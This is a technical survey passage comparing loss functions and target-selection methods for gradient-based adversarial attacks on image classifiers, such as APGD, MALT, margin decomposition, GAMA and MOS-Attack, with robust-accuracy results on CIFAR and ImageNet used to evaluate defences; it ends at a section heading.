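The broadest comparison comes from Croce and Hein, who had to decide which version of APGD to put into AutoAttack. They ran it with the untargeted DLR loss from five random starts, and with the targeted version of DLR once for each of nine wrong classes. Every run had 100 steps. These are some of the robust accuracies:

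| Data set and model | Untargeted, five restarts | Targeted, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry group's model | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| CIFAR-10, model with the largest gain | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained model | 31.66% | 28.48% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity model | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, Mądry group's model | 89.75% | 90.57% |

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases. It left robust accuracy 0.4 to 4.3 points lower in 28 of them and 5.8 to 12.5 points lower in the other seven. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model, where robust accuracy was 32.34% under the targeted attack and 31.27% under the untargeted one. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, beat both on that model, lowering robust accuracy to 20.44%.

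The targeted attack had a budget of 900 steps and the untargeted one had 500. The extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because Gowal and colleagues saw the same advantage with equal budgets.

On MNIST, again an exception, the targeted attack was 0.1 to 1.4 points weaker on six of the nine models, stronger on two and equal on one. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version for AutoAttack anyway, because Square Attack was stronger than either version on MNIST.

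Some untargeted attacks, such as the two-stage PMA, recover much of this advantage without a list of targets.

### Which classes to target

With ten classes, it is practical to target all nine wrong ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, running 100 steps on each wrong class would take 99,900 forward passes and 99,900 backward passes per image. AutoAttack therefore targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image.

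A high logit does not make a class easy to reach. In the one-number example, the second class is 4 below the true class and the third is 6 below, but the third class's logit changes more than twice as fast. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the targets by a score that takes this speed into account:

score(t) = (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖

The numerator is the gap to close and the denominator measures how quickly the image can close it. For a linear classifier, the score is exactly the smallest Euclidean change that makes class t overtake the true class, so the lowest score marks the easiest target. In the example the scores are 4/3, or 1.33, for the second class and 6/7, or 0.86, for the third. Only the third is within the limit of 1. (For an L-infinity ball, the exact divisor in a linear model would be the sum of the absolute values of the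 gradient difference's components.)

MALT calculates the score for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and then runs targeted APGD on the best nine. It computes the ranking once, at the original image, so the ranking is useful only if the gradients do not change much inside the ball. Melamed and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicted the logits of robust networks fairly well along an attack's path.

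On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack had failed to change, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Such images are rare. Across nine robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack. Scoring all ImageNet classes instead of 100 made no difference on the one model tested.

MALT's larger benefit was speed. It ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. The time saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks, not from the better ranking. Melamed and colleagues calculate that MALT needs at most 1,900 passes per image and AutoAttack 9,727, including 5,000 for Square Attack. Targeted APGD on the nine highest logits would need 1,800. The results therefore support dropping the other attacks on these models more strongly than they support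 the new ranking, and the highest logits remain a good first guess.

Aiming at a poorly chosen wrong class can make an attack succeed much less often. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) studied attacks that use a classifier's outputs but not its gradients. Against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 81% of images when untargeted and on only 53% when aimed at a random wrong class.

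One method runs the attack untargeted for a few steps and then fixes the leading wrong class as the target. With a larger budget, this raised the success rate of cross-entropy from 85.0% to 98.0%. The margin loss reached 98.7% with or without a fixed target. Fixing one plausible class thus keeps cross-entropy from spreading the attack over several wrong classes, which the margin loss already avoids.

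On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, aiming at one fixed wrong class made no significant difference with either attack tested. The test used only 50 images per model and one target per image. The result does not contradict the gains from multi-targeted attacks, which come from trying several classes in turn.

### When one particular class must win

Some attackers need the classifier to output a specific wrong label, such as that of a different road sign. The usual logit loss for such targeted attacks lowers only the highest logit among the non-target classes, which can let another of those classes overtake it. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) shows a CIFAR-10 image on which two non-target classes alternated as the top class until the attack ran out of steps.

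On the two defended models with reported counts, the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times at some radius for 226 of 512 images on one model and 265 of 512 on the other.

Their minimal difference loss, which the attack minimises, acts on all the competitors together:

minimal difference loss = Σ max(0, z_i − z_t)   (sum over all classes i)

A class contributes only while its logit is above the target's. (The published formula also adds 10⁻¹⁵ to each difference so that exact ties count.) In the running example with the third class as target, the loss is 9 + 3 = 12. Its gradient lowers the first and second logits equally and raises the target's with twice that weight. The fourth class contributes nothing because its logit is already below the target's. The usual loss would lower only the first logit until it fell below the second.

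Lin and colleagues tested the loss in APGD on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 16/255, with 20 random starts and one fixed target per image. On each model, APGD found 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples with this loss than with the best of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. The prediction also switched back and forth less often, which supports their explanation of the gain.

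It is less useful to an evaluator who accepts any error. If the prediction alternates between two classes, at least one of them is wrong, so the attack has already found an error. The difference z_t − z_y also avoids the problem, because it always compares the same two classes. Lin and colleagues returned to the margin loss for their own untargeted attack.

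## Why can an attack fail even when its gradient is not zero?

PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest at the current image. On a nonlinear network, this direction can lead to a part of the ball that contains no misclassified images, even if the gradient is accurate and far from zero. One 2020 paper attributes such failures to a conflict between the two logits in the margin loss, and another attributes them to a poor choice of direction in the first few steps. Both propose an opening stage that steers the attack before it maximises the margin alone.

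### When one logit sets the direction

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, ∇z_r for the runner-up and −∇z_y for the true class. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe what happens when one term is much larger than the other. Suppose an image has four pixel values with these gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
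| Runner-up's term, ∇z_r | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| True class's term, −∇z_y | −5 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Margin gradient (sum) | −4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The two terms have opposite signs at the first three pixels. At the first two, the true class's term is larger, so it determines the step, even though this step lowers the runner-up's logit.

In a linear network, this imbalance would not hurt the attack. A sign step of size α raises the margin by 12α, more than any other step of that size, whereas following the runner-up's term alone would lower it by 2α. The imbalance is a problem only if the logits are nonlinear. The true class's logit may then fall steeply at first and level off while it is still the highest, and the misclassified inputs may lie in the direction that the attack rejected at the start.

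Ma and colleagues show how an attack can fail with a nonzero gradient, using a two-class classifier and one input that can move by up to 2 in either direction. The true class's logit falls steeply to the right, so the attack moves to +2, where the classifier is still correct. The misclassified inputs are to the left, where the wrong class's logit rises. A multi-targeted attack would not help, because there is only one wrong class. Cross-entropy would not help either, because with two classes its gradient points in the same direction as the margin's.

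They found a similar shape around an image on a real defended network. The margin stayed flat in the direction that initially lowered the true class's logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction. An attack on this image could succeed by first making the classifier more confident in the true class.

### Measuring the imbalance

The gradient imbalance ratio considers only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. Let r_1 be the sum of the absolute values of the margin gradient over the pixels where the runner-up's term is larger, and r_2 the same sum where the true class's term is larger. Then

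gradient imbalance ratio = max( r_1 / r_2 , r_2 / r_1 )

In the example, the fourth pixel drops out because the terms agree there. This leaves r_1 = 1 and r_2 = 4 + 3 = 7, so the ratio is 7. A ratio of 1 means neither term dominates. Ma and colleagues averaged the ratio over 1,000 test images for each model and found much higher values for some defences than for standard adversarial training.

The ratio is a poor predictor of how badly an attack will fail. It ignores the pixels where the terms agree, so it can be high even when the terms conflict at only a few pixels. It also describes a single point, and the balance between the terms can change as the attack changes the image. For example, the defence MART has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training. Yet PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was only about 4 points higher than that of the attack Ma and colleagues propose for MART,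 compared with about 21 points higher for sensible adversarial training.

A more direct test ran the same attack, 20 steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255, with different losses, so any difference in strength must come from the loss. On a network with standard adversarial training, maximising either term alone gave a weaker attack than maximising the full margin. On four defences with high ratios, raising the runner-up's logit alone gave a stronger attack than maximising the full margin. Cross-entropy did about as well on these four as lowering the true class's logit alone, which suggests that the true-class term was determining cross-entropy's direction too.

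### The margin decomposition attack

Raising the runner-up's logit does not guarantee an error, because the true class's logit may rise with it. The margin decomposition (MD) attack therefore uses a single term only at the start:

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball.
2. For the first 20 of 100 steps, maximise one term alone. Successive runs alternate between raising the runner-up's logit and lowering the true class's.
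3. For the other 80 steps, maximise the full margin.
4. Keep the image with the highest margin from any step of any run.

In each stage, the step size starts at twice the radius and gradually falls to zero. A sign step of the starting size moves every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so the attack can leave an unhelpful region immediately.

Ma and colleagues tested MD on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 8/255. These defences date from 2018 to 2021, and the strongest has 62.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about 13 points below the best model in Bunzel's 2026 figures. The table shows the four defences whose robustness PGD overestimated most, followed by two ordinary ones. ODI (output diversified initialization) uses a random weighted sum of the logits as its loss for the first two steps, then maximises the margin. The attack on all nine targets is MultiTargeted,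 by Gowal and colleagues.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | ODI | MD | All nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 46.36% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 50.54% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 34.19% |
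| TRADES | 54.98% | 53.66% | 54.83% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.54% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.22% | 47.23% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.45% |

On the first four defences, robust accuracy was 21 to 28 points lower under MD than under PGD. PGD on the margin loss did no better than PGD on cross-entropy. MD was the strongest untargeted attack on all 17 models, beating the next best by 0.5 to 6.4 points. Ma and colleagues call a model susceptible to imbalanced gradients if this lead exceeds 2 points, and six models meet that criterion. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since robust accuracy on one of the other 11 was also 6.5 points lower under MD than under PGD.

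AutoAttack was stronger than MD on every model, so Ma and colleagues built an ensemble that replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with MD and a multi-targeted version of MD. Robust accuracy was lower under this ensemble than under AutoAttack on 13 models, by at most 0.40 points. It was equal on two models and higher on two. Imbalanced gradients were thus a serious problem for evaluations that relied on PGD, but a minor one for those that used AutoAttack.

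### How much of the gain comes from splitting the margin?

MD's first step is 16/255, twenty times the step size of PGD in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from larger steps rather than from separating the two terms. APGD also starts with a step of 16/255, and with DLR it lowered the accuracy of the first four defences by 10 to 20 points more than PGD did. MD lowered their accuracy by another 7 to 11 points. DLR is not the plain margin, so this gives only a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from larger steps.

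Ma and colleagues also varied the initial step size, and larger steps clearly made MD stronger. When they varied the length of the first stage from 5 to 50 steps, about 20 worked best. They did not test the same large steps without a first stage, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of splitting the margin.

The order of the stages had a small effect on the robust accuracy of the adversarial interpolation model, which was 45.07% in the normal order and 47.08% in the reverse order. When the attack used only the single terms, with no full-margin stage, robust accuracy was 45.72%.

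More restarts did not solve the problem. On 1,000 test images, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps left the adversarial interpolation model with 70.70% robust accuracy. Inaccurate gradients were not the cause either. Ma and colleagues ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, and it succeeded on only 24.8% of images. SPSA succeeded on 40.3% when it used MD's two-stage losses.

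### Label smoothing as a cause

Three of the four most affected defences use label smoothing, which moves part of each training label's weight from the true class to the wrong ones. This tends to make the network's logits for the wrong classes similar to each other. Ma and colleagues argue that these logits then depend only weakly on the pixels, so the true class's term dominates the margin gradient.

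They tested this by training the same type of network with and without label smoothing:

| Training | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing increased the imbalance ratio and made both networks look more robust under PGD, but not under MD. This is good evidence that label smoothing can make PGD overestimate robustness, but the reason is less certain. When the incorrect classes have nearly equal logits, small differences determine which one is the runner-up, so an attack may also fail because it starts towards a poor target class.

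### GAMA and the early direction

An attack that starts towards the wrong class is the failure that Sriramanan and colleagues had in mind when they designed their guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA). It maximises

L = p_r − p_y + λ Σ (p_i − p_i⁰)²   (sum over all classes i)

where p_i is the current softmax probability of class i and p_i⁰ is its probability on the clean image. The first two terms are the probability margin. The third rewards the attack for moving the output away from the clean one, in any direction. Its weight λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps.

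The extra term's gradient is 2λ Σ (p_i − p_i⁰) ∇p_i, which weights each class's probability gradient by how much that probability has already changed. The table gives an example with λ = 50.

| | True class | Runner-up | Third class | Fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Current probability | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Weight on ∇p_i from the margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
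| Weight on ∇p_i from the extra term | −6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The margin does not include the third class because that class is still behind the runner-up. The extra term pushes the attack towards the third class because its probability has risen most since the attack began. A class whose probability rises sharply in the first few steps may be easier to reach than the runner-up. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum, since the direction of each step depends on the results of earlier steps.

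The extra term cannot guide the attack at the clean image, where every difference p_i − p_i⁰ is zero. GAMA therefore starts by randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by the full radius. Its first steps are twice the radius, as in MD.

The weight must also fall to zero, because the extra term rewards any change, including greater confidence in the true class. With λ = 50, the combined loss rewards raising the true class's probability further once it is more than 0.01 above its clean value. In a test on a ResNet-18 defence trained by Sriramanan and colleagues, the attack left 48.40% robust accuracy without the extra term and 47.76% when the weight fell to zero over the usual 25 steps. Spreading the fall over all 100 steps left 50.64%, making the attack weaker than it was without the term.

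In a single 100-step run on each of ten CIFAR-10 defences, GAMA reduced robust accuracy by 2.1 to 5.4 points more than PGD with cross-entropy and by 0.9 to 3.1 points more than APGD with DLR. The resulting accuracy was within 0.4 points of that from an attack that ran separately against each of the five leading wrong classes. This supports the claim that GAMA can find a promising class without trying each one.

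But the extra term itself accounts for little of the gain. Sriramanan and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time on a TRADES model:

| Attack, 100 steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| PGD, logit margin | 54.19% |
| PGD, probability margin | 53.94% |
| With the extra term | 53.73% |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the logit margin produces more than half of the improvement, while the extra term adds only 0.21 points. The last step adds 0.44 points, which Sriramanan and colleagues appear to attribute to the random corner start.

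In 2024, Jain and Dutta attacked a vision transformer with GAMA and with PGD on cross-entropy. GAMA's lead grew from 1.3 points at a radius of 4/255 to 2.9 points at 16/255.

### A lopsided gradient or a poor start?

The two explanations overlap, because a lopsided gradient is one possible reason for a poor start, but they predict different results for attacks that try every wrong class. If an attack fails only because it heads for a poorly chosen class, trying all nine wrong classes should fix it. If the true class's term dominates the gradient, it may do so whichever class the attack targets, so trying all nine may not help.

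Ma and colleagues' results suggest that both problems occur. On the feature scattering model, trying all nine target classes lowered robust accuracy from 69.35% to 43.37%, close to MD's result, so the choice of class was probably the main difficulty. Accuracy fell less on the adversarial interpolation model, from 73.05% to 66.30%, and on the bilateral adversarial training model, from 61.20% to 57.51%, so a poor choice of class cannot explain most of the failure on these two models.

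An attack may not need to correct the imbalance itself, since a different early direction or a larger early move may be enough to escape. Targeted APGD with DLR, which takes larger steps, lowered the robust accuracy of those two models to 37.53% and 38.55%. ODI also recovered most of MD's gain on all four defences, although its first two steps follow random weights on the logits and do not single out the neglected term.

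On ordinary robust models, MD and GAMA are about equally strong. Both papers appear to have tested the same two released models, RST and AT-PT. RST's robust accuracy was 59.77% under MD and 59.81% under a single run of GAMA, and AT-PT's was 55.22% and 55.24%. The explanations would be easiest to tell apart on the four defences where MD gained most, but neither paper reports GAMA results for them.

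Xie and colleagues published a broader test of MD in late 2024 and revised it in 2025. On 29 newer models, MD left robust accuracy 0.7 to 2.0 points lower than PGD with the margin loss did, but 0.04 to 0.68 points higher than AutoAttack did. MD's advantage over PGD therefore extends beyond the defences that prompted the attack.

This test provides little evidence about the imbalance, because each image received only one run, so the first stage used only one of the two terms. Going by the numbering in the published formula, that stage lowered the true class's logit, the term that supposedly dominates already. Plain PGD with MIFPE, Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy, came within 0.4 points of MD on 28 of the 29 models and was stronger than MD on eight. Xie and colleagues also tried their own two-stage attack, PMA, with two runs of 50 steps so that both terms were used. This was slightly weaker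 than one run of 100 steps on all six models tested.

Xie and colleagues did not test GAMA, and there appears to be no direct comparison of the two explanations from 2025 or 2026. Researchers could compare them by running MD, GAMA and a margin attack with equally large steps on the defences that use label smoothing.

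## Do several losses together beat one?

No attack loss is strongest on every model, so evaluators often use several. They can run a separate attack with each loss and pool the successes, change the loss partway through a single run, or increase several losses at once. All three methods usually find more errors than one loss does. But some of them also use more computation, and an attack with only one loss would also find a few more errors if it were given more computation.

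### Pooling separate runs

In a pool of attacks, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Adding an attack either breaks some of the remaining images or changes nothing, so robust accuracy under the pool can never be higher than under its strongest attack alone.

The gain from combining losses depends on whether the attacks succeed on different images. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and 500 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, confined to the ball, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy was 43.45% under PGD and 43.72% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the images, only PGD on another 1.84%, and only Carlini and Wagner's on another 1.57%. Pooling the two lowers robust accuracy to 41.88%, about 1.6 points below PGD alone.

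AutoAttack is a pool of four attacks:

| Attack | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Untargeted gradient attack | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Gradient attack on each of nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | Search for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Random search without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

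FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat near the current image and moves towards it. FAB and Square Attack differ from APGD in how they search as well as in what they maximise, so AutoAttack's strength does not come only from combining losses.

The cross-entropy run adds very little once targeted DLR has run. Croce and Hein report robust accuracy for each attack and for all four combined, and the gap between targeted DLR and the combined result is the most that the other three attacks together can have added. On 19 of 25 CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 8/255, the gap was at most 0.30 points. On the other six it was between 0.65 and 4.26 points, but FAB alone was stronger than targeted DLR on four of those. On MNIST the gap reached 5.6 points, nearly all of it due to Square Attack. Across all 49 models, the cross-entropy run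 beat targeted DLR only once, by 0.04 points.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested this more directly in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026). They ran targeted APGD on eight robust models, alone and pooled with a cross-entropy run. The pooled robust accuracy was between 0.03 points lower and 0.02 points higher than with targeted APGD alone. Pooling cannot raise robust accuracy, so the targeted runs must have differed slightly between the two tests, probably in their random starting points. Any effect of adding cross-entropy was no larger than this noise.

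Cross-entropy is more useful against randomised defences, whose output for the same image varies from run to run. Maximising it makes the true class as improbable as possible, which helps because an image that barely crosses the decision boundary may cross back on the next run. Croce and Hein tested nine such defences, and cross-entropy was stronger than untargeted DLR on all of them. On one, robust accuracy was 30.1% with cross-entropy, 31.9% with DLR and 26.3% with the better of the two for each image. Pooling two runs of the same loss might have produced part of this gain, but they did not test that.

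On ordinary robust models, further attacks lower the measured accuracy only slightly below AutoAttack's figure. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, lists the lowest known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure. For 11 CIFAR-10 models, adding the MultiTargeted attack to the pool produced the lowest known accuracy, but it was only 0.01 to 0.13 points lower. For the top-ranked CIFAR-100 model, AutoAttack's figure is 42.67% and the lowest known is 42.66%.

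Pooling losses does not help when all the attacks share a weakness. AutoAttack left MeanSparse, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's figures, with 75.28% robust accuracy. According to RobustBench, APGD lowered this to 73.10% when the attacker replaced one layer's gradient with an approximation. None of AutoAttack's gradient attacks uses this approximation, so no choice of loss within the pool could have made up for its absence.

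### Changing the loss during a run

A pool starts each attack from scratch. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos instead split one PGD run into equal stages that used different losses. Each stage started from the image the previous one had reached. They used 100 steps, a fixed step size of a quarter of the radius, and no restarts.

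They also compared this method with a pool and with a weighted sum of the two losses, always with 100 steps in total. Averaged over their 15 CIFAR-10 models, the results are:

| Use of the 100 steps | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 58.47% |
| Margin loss only | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum, two different mixtures | 57.09% and 56.87% |
| 50 steps on each loss, pooled | 56.08% |
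| 50 steps on cross-entropy, then 50 on the margin loss | 55.80% |

Splitting the budget between two pooled runs lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points compared with the margin loss alone. Starting the second run from the first run's image lowered it by another 0.28 points. Neither gain can come from extra computation. Repeating the same attack helped much less. In a version with three losses and a decreasing step size, increasing the runs from one to five lowered robust accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.18 points.

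The weighted sum did little better than the margin loss alone. When the classifier is confident, cross-entropy has a far smaller gradient than the margin loss, so the gradient of an equal mixture comes almost entirely from the margin loss at the start of the attack.

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss during an attack beat using either loss alone on all 25 models in the study. The average gain over the better single loss was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed the result by at most 0.06 points in either direction. Switching therefore helps only if the two losses move the attack in different directions, and the margin loss and DLR are too similar for that.

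The order of the losses also matters. Starting with cross-entropy beat starting with the margin loss by 0.21 to 0.94 points on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for rescaled cross-entropy, that an attack works better when it spreads its weight over several wrong classes at first and concentrates on one later. Starting with the margin loss still beat using either loss alone.

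Antoniou and colleagues suggest that this also explains why MD, the attack that begins with only one term of the margin, succeeds. Their three-stage attack used cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, each of which contains several logits and should be affected by the imbalance that MD was meant to fix. With MD's step sizes, it was still stronger than MD on 13 of 15 models, by 0.15 points on average over the 13 or so. But these models do not include the four defences on which MD gained most over PGD, so the result is little evidence of whether imbalance matters there.

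### Hybrid APGD

Al-Najjar and Jelasity applied the same idea to APGD, which computes one gradient before entering its main loop. Their variant A takes this first gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from untargeted DLR, while variant B does the reverse.

Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR stage. These steps push each image away from the class with its tenth-highest logit, which is the lowest-ranked class on CIFAR-10, by minimising the targeted DLR loss for that class. The attack switches to ordinary DLR at the first large jump in the share of images whose tenth-ranked class is unchanged from the previous step.

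These are the results on a CIFAR-10 model with 92.44% clean accuracy:

| APGD version | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| Variant B (DLR, then cross-entropy) | 69.55% | 274 |
| Untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Variant A (cross-entropy, then DLR) | 67.67% | 276 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

Variant A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. On all 12 models, variant A was stronger than untargeted DLR, and A+ was stronger than A. A+ differed from the targeted attack by at most 0.18 points on 11 models and by 0.70 on the other. The untargeted versions took almost the same time, so extra runs do not explain the gain.

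Variant B was weaker than DLR alone, although the reverse order had still helped in the earlier study. The difference probably comes from how the two attacks divide their steps. The earlier attack used each loss for half its steps, while variant B uses DLR only for its first gradient and cross-entropy for the rest.

A single cross-entropy gradient improves DLR by a surprising amount. APGD's large first step gives the first gradient unusual influence, and APGD's record of its best point may also contribute. Cross-entropy is never negative, whereas DLR is never positive on a correctly classified image. If variant A keeps the initial cross-entropy value as its best loss so far, no later DLR value can exceed it until the image is misclassified. APGD would then return to its starting point each time it halved its step, making the run a series of restarts with shrinking steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity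 do not mention resetting the record, so part of the gain could come from these restarts.

### A longer sequence

SDM, short for sequential difference maximisation, usually has five stages, and longer runs repeat the whole cycle. The first stage only lowers the true class's probability, p_y. In each later stage n, the loss for a correctly classified image is essentially

(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n))

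where p_r is the runner-up's probability and p_(n) is the nth-highest probability. In stage 2, p_(n) is p_r itself, and only a tiny added constant keeps the denominator above zero. Sign steps in this stage therefore follow the probability margin. The later stages resemble DLR, because they also push down the class in third, fourth or fifth place.

With 500 steps, SDM left the network from the overlap experiment with 41.21% robust accuracy, compared with 41.30% for AutoAttack. Over eight combinations of data set and defence, Liu and colleagues found SDM 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack on average, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack made AutoAttack 0.41 points stronger on average.

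These results show that one sequence can nearly match a large pool. How much the sequence itself contributes is unclear, because Liu and colleagues compared SDM with PGD, APGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, but not with the probability margin alone. In their shortest runs, which had 10 steps, five stages of two steps were on average 4.5 points stronger than two stages of five. The two-stage version uses half its steps to lower p_y, so much of that difference may come from reaching the margin stage too late.

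### Raising several losses at once

MOS-Attack, by Guo and colleagues, optimises several losses in the same step. Its full version, MOS-8, uses cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a boosted cross-entropy that also penalises a high runner-up probability, and four losses found by automated searches.

One altered image may not be able to maximise all eight, so the attack can keep a set of K altered images. For each loss, it takes the highest value that any image in the set reaches. It then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. Since the maximum and minimum both have kinks where the gradient jumps, Guo and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations:

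g = −μ log Σ_i [ 1 / Σ_k exp(f_i(k)/μ) ]

Here f_i(k) is the value of loss i on altered image k, and μ controls the smoothing. APGD then maximises g over all K images together.

For example, suppose μ = 1 and two losses have the values 3 and 0 on the first image, and 1 and 2 on the second. The first loss has a highest value of 3 and the second has a highest value of 2, so the second loss receives more of the weight in the gradient, 73%. Of that share, 88% goes to the second image, where the second loss is already higher. Different images can therefore be used to raise different losses.

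The method compares raw loss values even though the losses have different scales, so one loss can get almost all the weight and the others may have little influence. If the attack combined only cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on one image with the running example's logits, and μ were 1, the margin loss would get 99% of the weight because its value of −6 is far below the other two.

Guo and colleagues tested MOS-8 on 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models, with 50 steps per altered image. The fairest comparison is between MOS-8 with eight images and a pool of eight separate APGD runs, one per loss, because both need 400 forward and backward passes. On CIFAR-10, joint optimisation was hardly better than pooling. MOS-8 was stronger on nine models, equal on two and weaker on one, but its largest advantage was 0.18 points and most were below 0.05.

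MOS-8 has a clearer advantage when computation is limited. Using a single altered image, and thus an eighth of the computation, it came within 0.4 points of the eight pooled runs on every CIFAR-10 model and within 0.5 points on ImageNet.

### How MOS-Attack picks three losses

To find a smaller set of losses, Guo and colleagues examined the altered images that MOS-8 produced with K = 8. For each original image, they looked for a few altered versions that together reached nearly the highest value of every loss. Then, for each of these versions, they listed the losses on which it scored over 75% of the best normalised value.

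On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of the selected versions scored highly on all eight losses, so the losses seldom conflict. Among the rest, two groups stood out. Two of the searched losses tended to rise together, and the other six losses formed the second group. Guo and colleagues chose one searched loss from the first group and two from the second, and called the result MOS-3\*. For comparison, MOS-3 combines cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. The table shows robust accuracy with one altered image and 50 steps:

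| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | MOS-3 | MOS-3\* | MOS-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2021) | 68.57% | 68.81% | 66.49% | 66.67% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2020) | 68.11% | 68.37% | 66.09% | 66.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi, 2021) | 69.55% | 69.77% | 66.97% | 67.21% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 40.98% | 41.18% | 39.14% | 39.24% |

MOS-3 was slightly weaker than cross-entropy alone on all four models, so optimising several losses jointly does not help by itself. The improvement came from the searched losses. When Guo and colleagues ran the eight losses separately, a searched loss was always the strongest.

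The value of the grouping is therefore uncertain. MOS-3\* covers both groups while MOS-3 covers only one, but MOS-3\* also consists entirely of searched losses. Testing a trio of searched and hand-designed losses from both groups would help separate the two explanations, as would the results of each searched loss on its own.

### The three approaches on one model

Guo and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 model on which Al-Najjar and Jelasity reported the times above. This makes it possible to compare the approaches directly:

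| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 50 | 70.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 250 | 70.09% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 100 | 68.23% |
| MOS-8, one altered image | 50 | 67.75% |
| Eight losses, pooled | 400 | 67.56% |
| MOS-8, five altered images | 250 | 67.51% |
| Hybrid APGD, variant A+ | about 100 | 67.44% |
| Eight losses with five runs each, pooled | 2,000 | 67.33% |
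| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 67.29% |

RobustBench gives 67.31% for AutoAttack on this model, so the last few rows are probably close to the limit of current attacks. Running cross-entropy five times instead of once gained only 0.19 points. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR gained about 2 points, and switching losses during the run, as the hybrid does, gained another 0.8 with almost no extra computation. The targeted attack's 800 additional steps then gained just 0.15. On this model, nearly all of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from the choice and order of losses rather than from extra runs.

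## Can a computer search find better attack losses?

Automated search has found losses that beat the usual hand-made ones by about one to two percentage points on adversarially trained models. Such losses also account for most of MOS-Attack's advantage over cross-entropy. One search builds new formulas from arithmetic operations. Two others keep the known losses and look for the best combination of loss, attack and settings. That choice can matter much more on unusual defences.

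### Building a formula from parts

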